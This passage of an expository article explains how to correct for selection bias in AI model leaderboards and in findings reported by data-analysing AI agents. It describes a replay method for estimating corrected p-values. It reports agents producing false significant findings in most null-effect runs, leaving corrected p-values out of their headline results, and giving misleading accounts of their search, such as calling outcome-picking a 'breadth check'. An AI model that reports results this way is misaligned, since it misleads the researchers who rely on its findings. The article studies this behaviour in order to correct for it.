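A single model with no real advantage leads by 2.54 standard errors or more about 0.55% of the time. Among nine such independent models, at least one does so about 5% of the time. The same is true of 27 versions with a correlation of 0.71, which is why those 27 count as about nine independent models.

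### The sensitivity curve

An outsider usually doesn't know how many versions there are or how correlated they are. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could withstand at each possible value of the lowest correlation between versions, and plot the results as a curve.

One example is the top model on the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. On the curve, the limit at a correlation of 0.56 is 17 versions. If every pair of hidden versions had at least that correlation, the lead would be convincing if the company had tested 17 versions, but not if it had tested 27. The limit is 13 at a correlation of 0.42 and 11 under Bonferroni. The curve doesn't estimate how many versions the company really tested.

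These limits assume that the standard error and the correlation with the rival are exact, but Yang and Chen had to estimate both from the winner's own results. Allowing for errors in these estimates reduces the limit from 17 versions to 8. The lead would withstand 27 versions only if every pair of versions had a correlation of at least 0.85. In the most uniform of the twelve public families that Yang and Chen measured on the same score, the lowest correlation between any pair was 0.79. The claim to the top spot is therefore unconvincing if the company tested 27 versions, unless they were unusually alike.

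Meta's count of 27 for Llama 4 isn't extreme. In the Open LLM Leaderboard's public history, 3.2% of the 1,663 organizations openly submitted at least 27 models.

Most leads on this leaderboard were too small for hidden versions to matter. Yang and Chen compared models with the nearest lower-ranked model from another provider, which gave 394 claimed leads. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 391 fell short of 1.645 standard errors even assuming that nobody had tested any other version. This doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. Neighbours in a list of almost 400 models are bound to have similar scores, and the benchmark is too short to separate them.

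Three claims passed the uncorrected test. With 27 hidden versions and a lowest correlation of 0.56, the leads of 1.81 and 2.61 standard errors fail under both Bonferroni and the new method. The third lead, of 3.26, passes Bonferroni. The new method can't be applied to it because the rival's errors were so similar to the winner's that the formula works only if the hidden versions have correlations of at least 0.75. On the leaderboard's second edition, a lead of 3.01 passes under every version of the correction.

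An evaluator who suspects that the company tested about 27 versions can first check the size of the lead. If it is below 1.6 standard errors, it is unconvincing whatever the company did in private. If it is above 2.9, it passes the Bonferroni correction, so the evaluator doesn't need to guess a correlation. The sensitivity curve is useful for leads between these two values.

A lead that passes shows that at least one of the company's versions is better than the rival, but that may not be the released one. The method doesn't give a corrected score, so an outsider can only estimate one under a range of assumptions. In the 500-task example, if the 27 versions were equally good and had correlations between 0.42 and 0.86, the published score would be 1.5 to 3.1 points too high on average.

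A leaderboard operator who has every version's results doesn't need to assume a correlation. The operator can draw bootstrap samples of the tasks and record, for each sample, the largest chance error in any version's lead, measured in standard errors. The threshold is the value that 95% of these maxima stay below. It reflects how similar the versions are, because all of them are scored on the same sampled tasks.

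### When the selector can run again

Bonferroni and the sensitivity curve both need a list of candidates, even if only its length matters. An AI agent that analyses data, such as one an evaluator might use to search test logs for differences between two models, may have no such list. It looks at the data, revises its plan as it tries a few analyses, and reports one of them.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often such agents report false findings. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and 18 outcome measures, and set every effect of the programme to zero. They then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". An agent that chose its analysis in advance would find a significant effect about 5% of the time. The actual shares were much higher:

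| Agent | Share of runs with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would produce a significant result about 60% of the time. The agents could also choose among subgroups and ways to set up the analysis, which gave them many more chances.

Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. A simple example is an agent that chooses between two analyses, A and B. It reports A with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is A's p-value, so it is more likely to report A when A's result looks stronger. If A has no real effect, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent reports A half the time. When A's result is significant, with a p-value of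 5% or less, the agent reports A 97.5% of the time. Reported results from A are therefore significant $0.975/0.5=1.95$ times as often as they should be, or 9.75% of the time instead of 5%.

The ratio of these two probabilities is the selection multiplier:

$$\lambda=\frac{P(\text{agent reports A, given a p-value of } p \text{ or less})}{P(\text{agent reports A})}.$$

The corrected p-value is $\lambda p$. If the agent chooses A without regard to its result, $\lambda$ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

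### Replaying the agent

For a real agent, nobody knows these probabilities, but an evaluator can estimate them by running the agent again:

1. Save the code of the analysis that the agent reported, together with its p-value $p$.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, without repeating any participant.
3. Run the saved code on each subsample. Put the subsamples with a p-value of $p$ or less in a favourable group and the rest in an unfavourable group.
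4. Start the agent afresh on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and record whether it chooses the same analysis again.

Let $a_1$ be the share of replays in the favourable group that choose the same analysis, and $a_0$ the share in the unfavourable group. If there is no real effect, a new dataset would be favourable with probability $p$, so the corrected p-value is

$$\frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0}.$$

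The subsamples have to look like real data. In early experiments, agents noticed that the participant numbers in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time on the discrepancy, so the researchers adjusted the documentation for each replay. The subsamples also have to be small compared with the full dataset. The full dataset may have unusual features that led the agent to choose this analysis, and a small subsample is less likely to show them.

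Gunsilius and colleagues applied the method to a well-known dataset on fast-food restaurants, which the economists David Card and Alan Krueger had collected to study a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding. It reported that the rise had increased employment by about three full-time jobs per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. In the replays, it chose the same analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable cases (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%). The corrected p-value is

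$$\frac{0.0252\times0.126}{0.0252\times0.126+0.9748\times0.072}\approx0.043,$$

which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.72. The corrected value is still below 0.05, but only just. With a limited number of replays the estimate is itself uncertain, and its upper 95% bound is 0.052. Gunsilius and colleagues call a finding significant only if this upper bound is below 0.05, so by their rule the result doesn't quite pass.

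A finding can also remain statistically significant after the correction. In survey data from 46 countries, GPT-6-Luna found that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed. The correction raised this finding's p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299, with a multiplier of 2.42, and the upper bound stayed below 0.05.

### How well replaying works and what it costs

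On the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% of datasets to 5.1%. The researchers also took data from three published studies and either shuffled the treatment labels or invented a treatment that never took place. On these datasets, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%.

Where the multiplier could be estimated on the simulated trials, its median was between 17 and 19. A multiplier of 19 turns a reported p-value of 0.01 into 0.19, and only findings with a reported p-value below about 0.0026 remain significant. This makes real effects harder to confirm. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect in 78.8% of datasets, and the replay method detected it in 49.5%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%.

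Replaying also takes a lot of compute. The 5.1% result took 640 replays for each finding, and the restaurant example took 3,000. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, the agent never chose the original analysis again, so replaying gave no estimate. A more specific prompt makes such failures less likely because it leaves the agent fewer analyses to choose from.

The method assumes that the selection multiplier is about the same on small subsamples as on the full data, and that the p-value would have been correct if someone had fixed the analysis in advance. The participants or other sampled units must be independent. The agent must also describe its analysis accurately, since the method relies on recognizing when two runs chose the same analysis. For the restaurant data, a stronger model checked these matches.

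The researcher also has to keep the prompt fixed. If they read the first result, ask the agent to try another outcome and report the second result, they have made a choice that the replays don't repeat.

### Why the agents' own corrections fell short

Some agents noticed that they had run many tests and corrected for it themselves, often with the Bonferroni correction or Holm's refinement of it. Holm's method treats the smallest p-value as Bonferroni does and is more lenient with the others. Both are valid if someone fixes the list of tests before seeing the data. The agents instead counted the tests they ran, and that number depended on what they found along the way.

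On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and multiplied its p-value by that count, raising it from 0.027 to 0.70. In 200 other runs, on full datasets with shuffled treatment labels, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252. A complete list would have to include every analysis the agent might have reported on different data, and the replays produced 129 of those. Multiplying 0.027 by 38 or more gives the maximum p-value of 1, so correcting with a valid list would leave no evidence for the finding. The replay method gave a much lower p-value, 0.053, because this agent's choice of analysis depended only moderately on the result.

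The agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. On the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant main findings. The other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs, but none of the four ever gave the corrected p-value as its headline result. The opening paragraphs of the written reports included the corrected p-value for 7% to 25% of the significant findings, so a reader who stopped there would usually have seen a false finding with a low p-value.

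When an agent did apply its correction, it could lose real effects. GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis for all 49 simulated datasets that had a real effect. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the runs and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 effects in its conclusions, while a correction based on how often it chose that analysis would have kept 39.

An agent's own account of its search isn't reliable either. In the immigration example, GPT-6-Luna ran the same analysis on six outcomes, called this a "breadth check" in its log, and then picked the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with its strongest result on the restaurant data, and its multiplier there was close to 1. However, it had often recognized the famous dataset, and on the simulated trials it reported false findings 74% of the time. The correction is therefore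 still needed on other datasets when a model behaves well on one.

### Choosing a correction

The available records usually determine which correction method an evaluator can use. If several methods are possible, the evaluator should pick one before seeing how each would change the result.

| What the evaluator has | Method | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-by-task results for every candidate | Bootstrap with smaller samples, or repeated splitting | Corrected score; the bootstrap also gives a leading tier | Misses candidates that aren't in the table |
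| Only the total scores of every candidate | Shrinkage | Corrected score | Depends on the assumed spread of true quality |
| One lead and a reliable count of versions | Bonferroni | Whether the lead is convincing | Too strict if the versions are very similar |
| One lead and no count | Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve | How many hidden versions the lead could withstand | Nobody outside the company can check the correlation |
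| An agent that can run again on parts of the data | Replays, as in Gunsilius and colleagues | Corrected p-value | Expensive, and fails if the agent rarely repeats its choice |
| None of these | Fresh test | A new score without selection bias | Needs new tasks and access to the system |

Some problems need a fresh test even if the records are complete. If a developer used the scores of earlier versions to design each new one, neither the bootstrap nor the sensitivity curve applies. Replaying the search can work, but only if an agent carried out the whole search without human guidance. None of the corrections removes contamination, and none can recover the true score if a person chose the result by judgement and kept no record of the alternatives.

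A new measurement is also necessary when the decision is close. If a contract requires a success rate of 78%, a corrected score of 78.3% doesn't establish that the system meets the requirement, because the typical remaining error in the simulation was about 1.5 points. Testing on 500 new tasks wouldn't establish it either, since a score near 78% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. With 2,000 new tasks, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, small enough to tell 78% from 81% but not from 78.3%.
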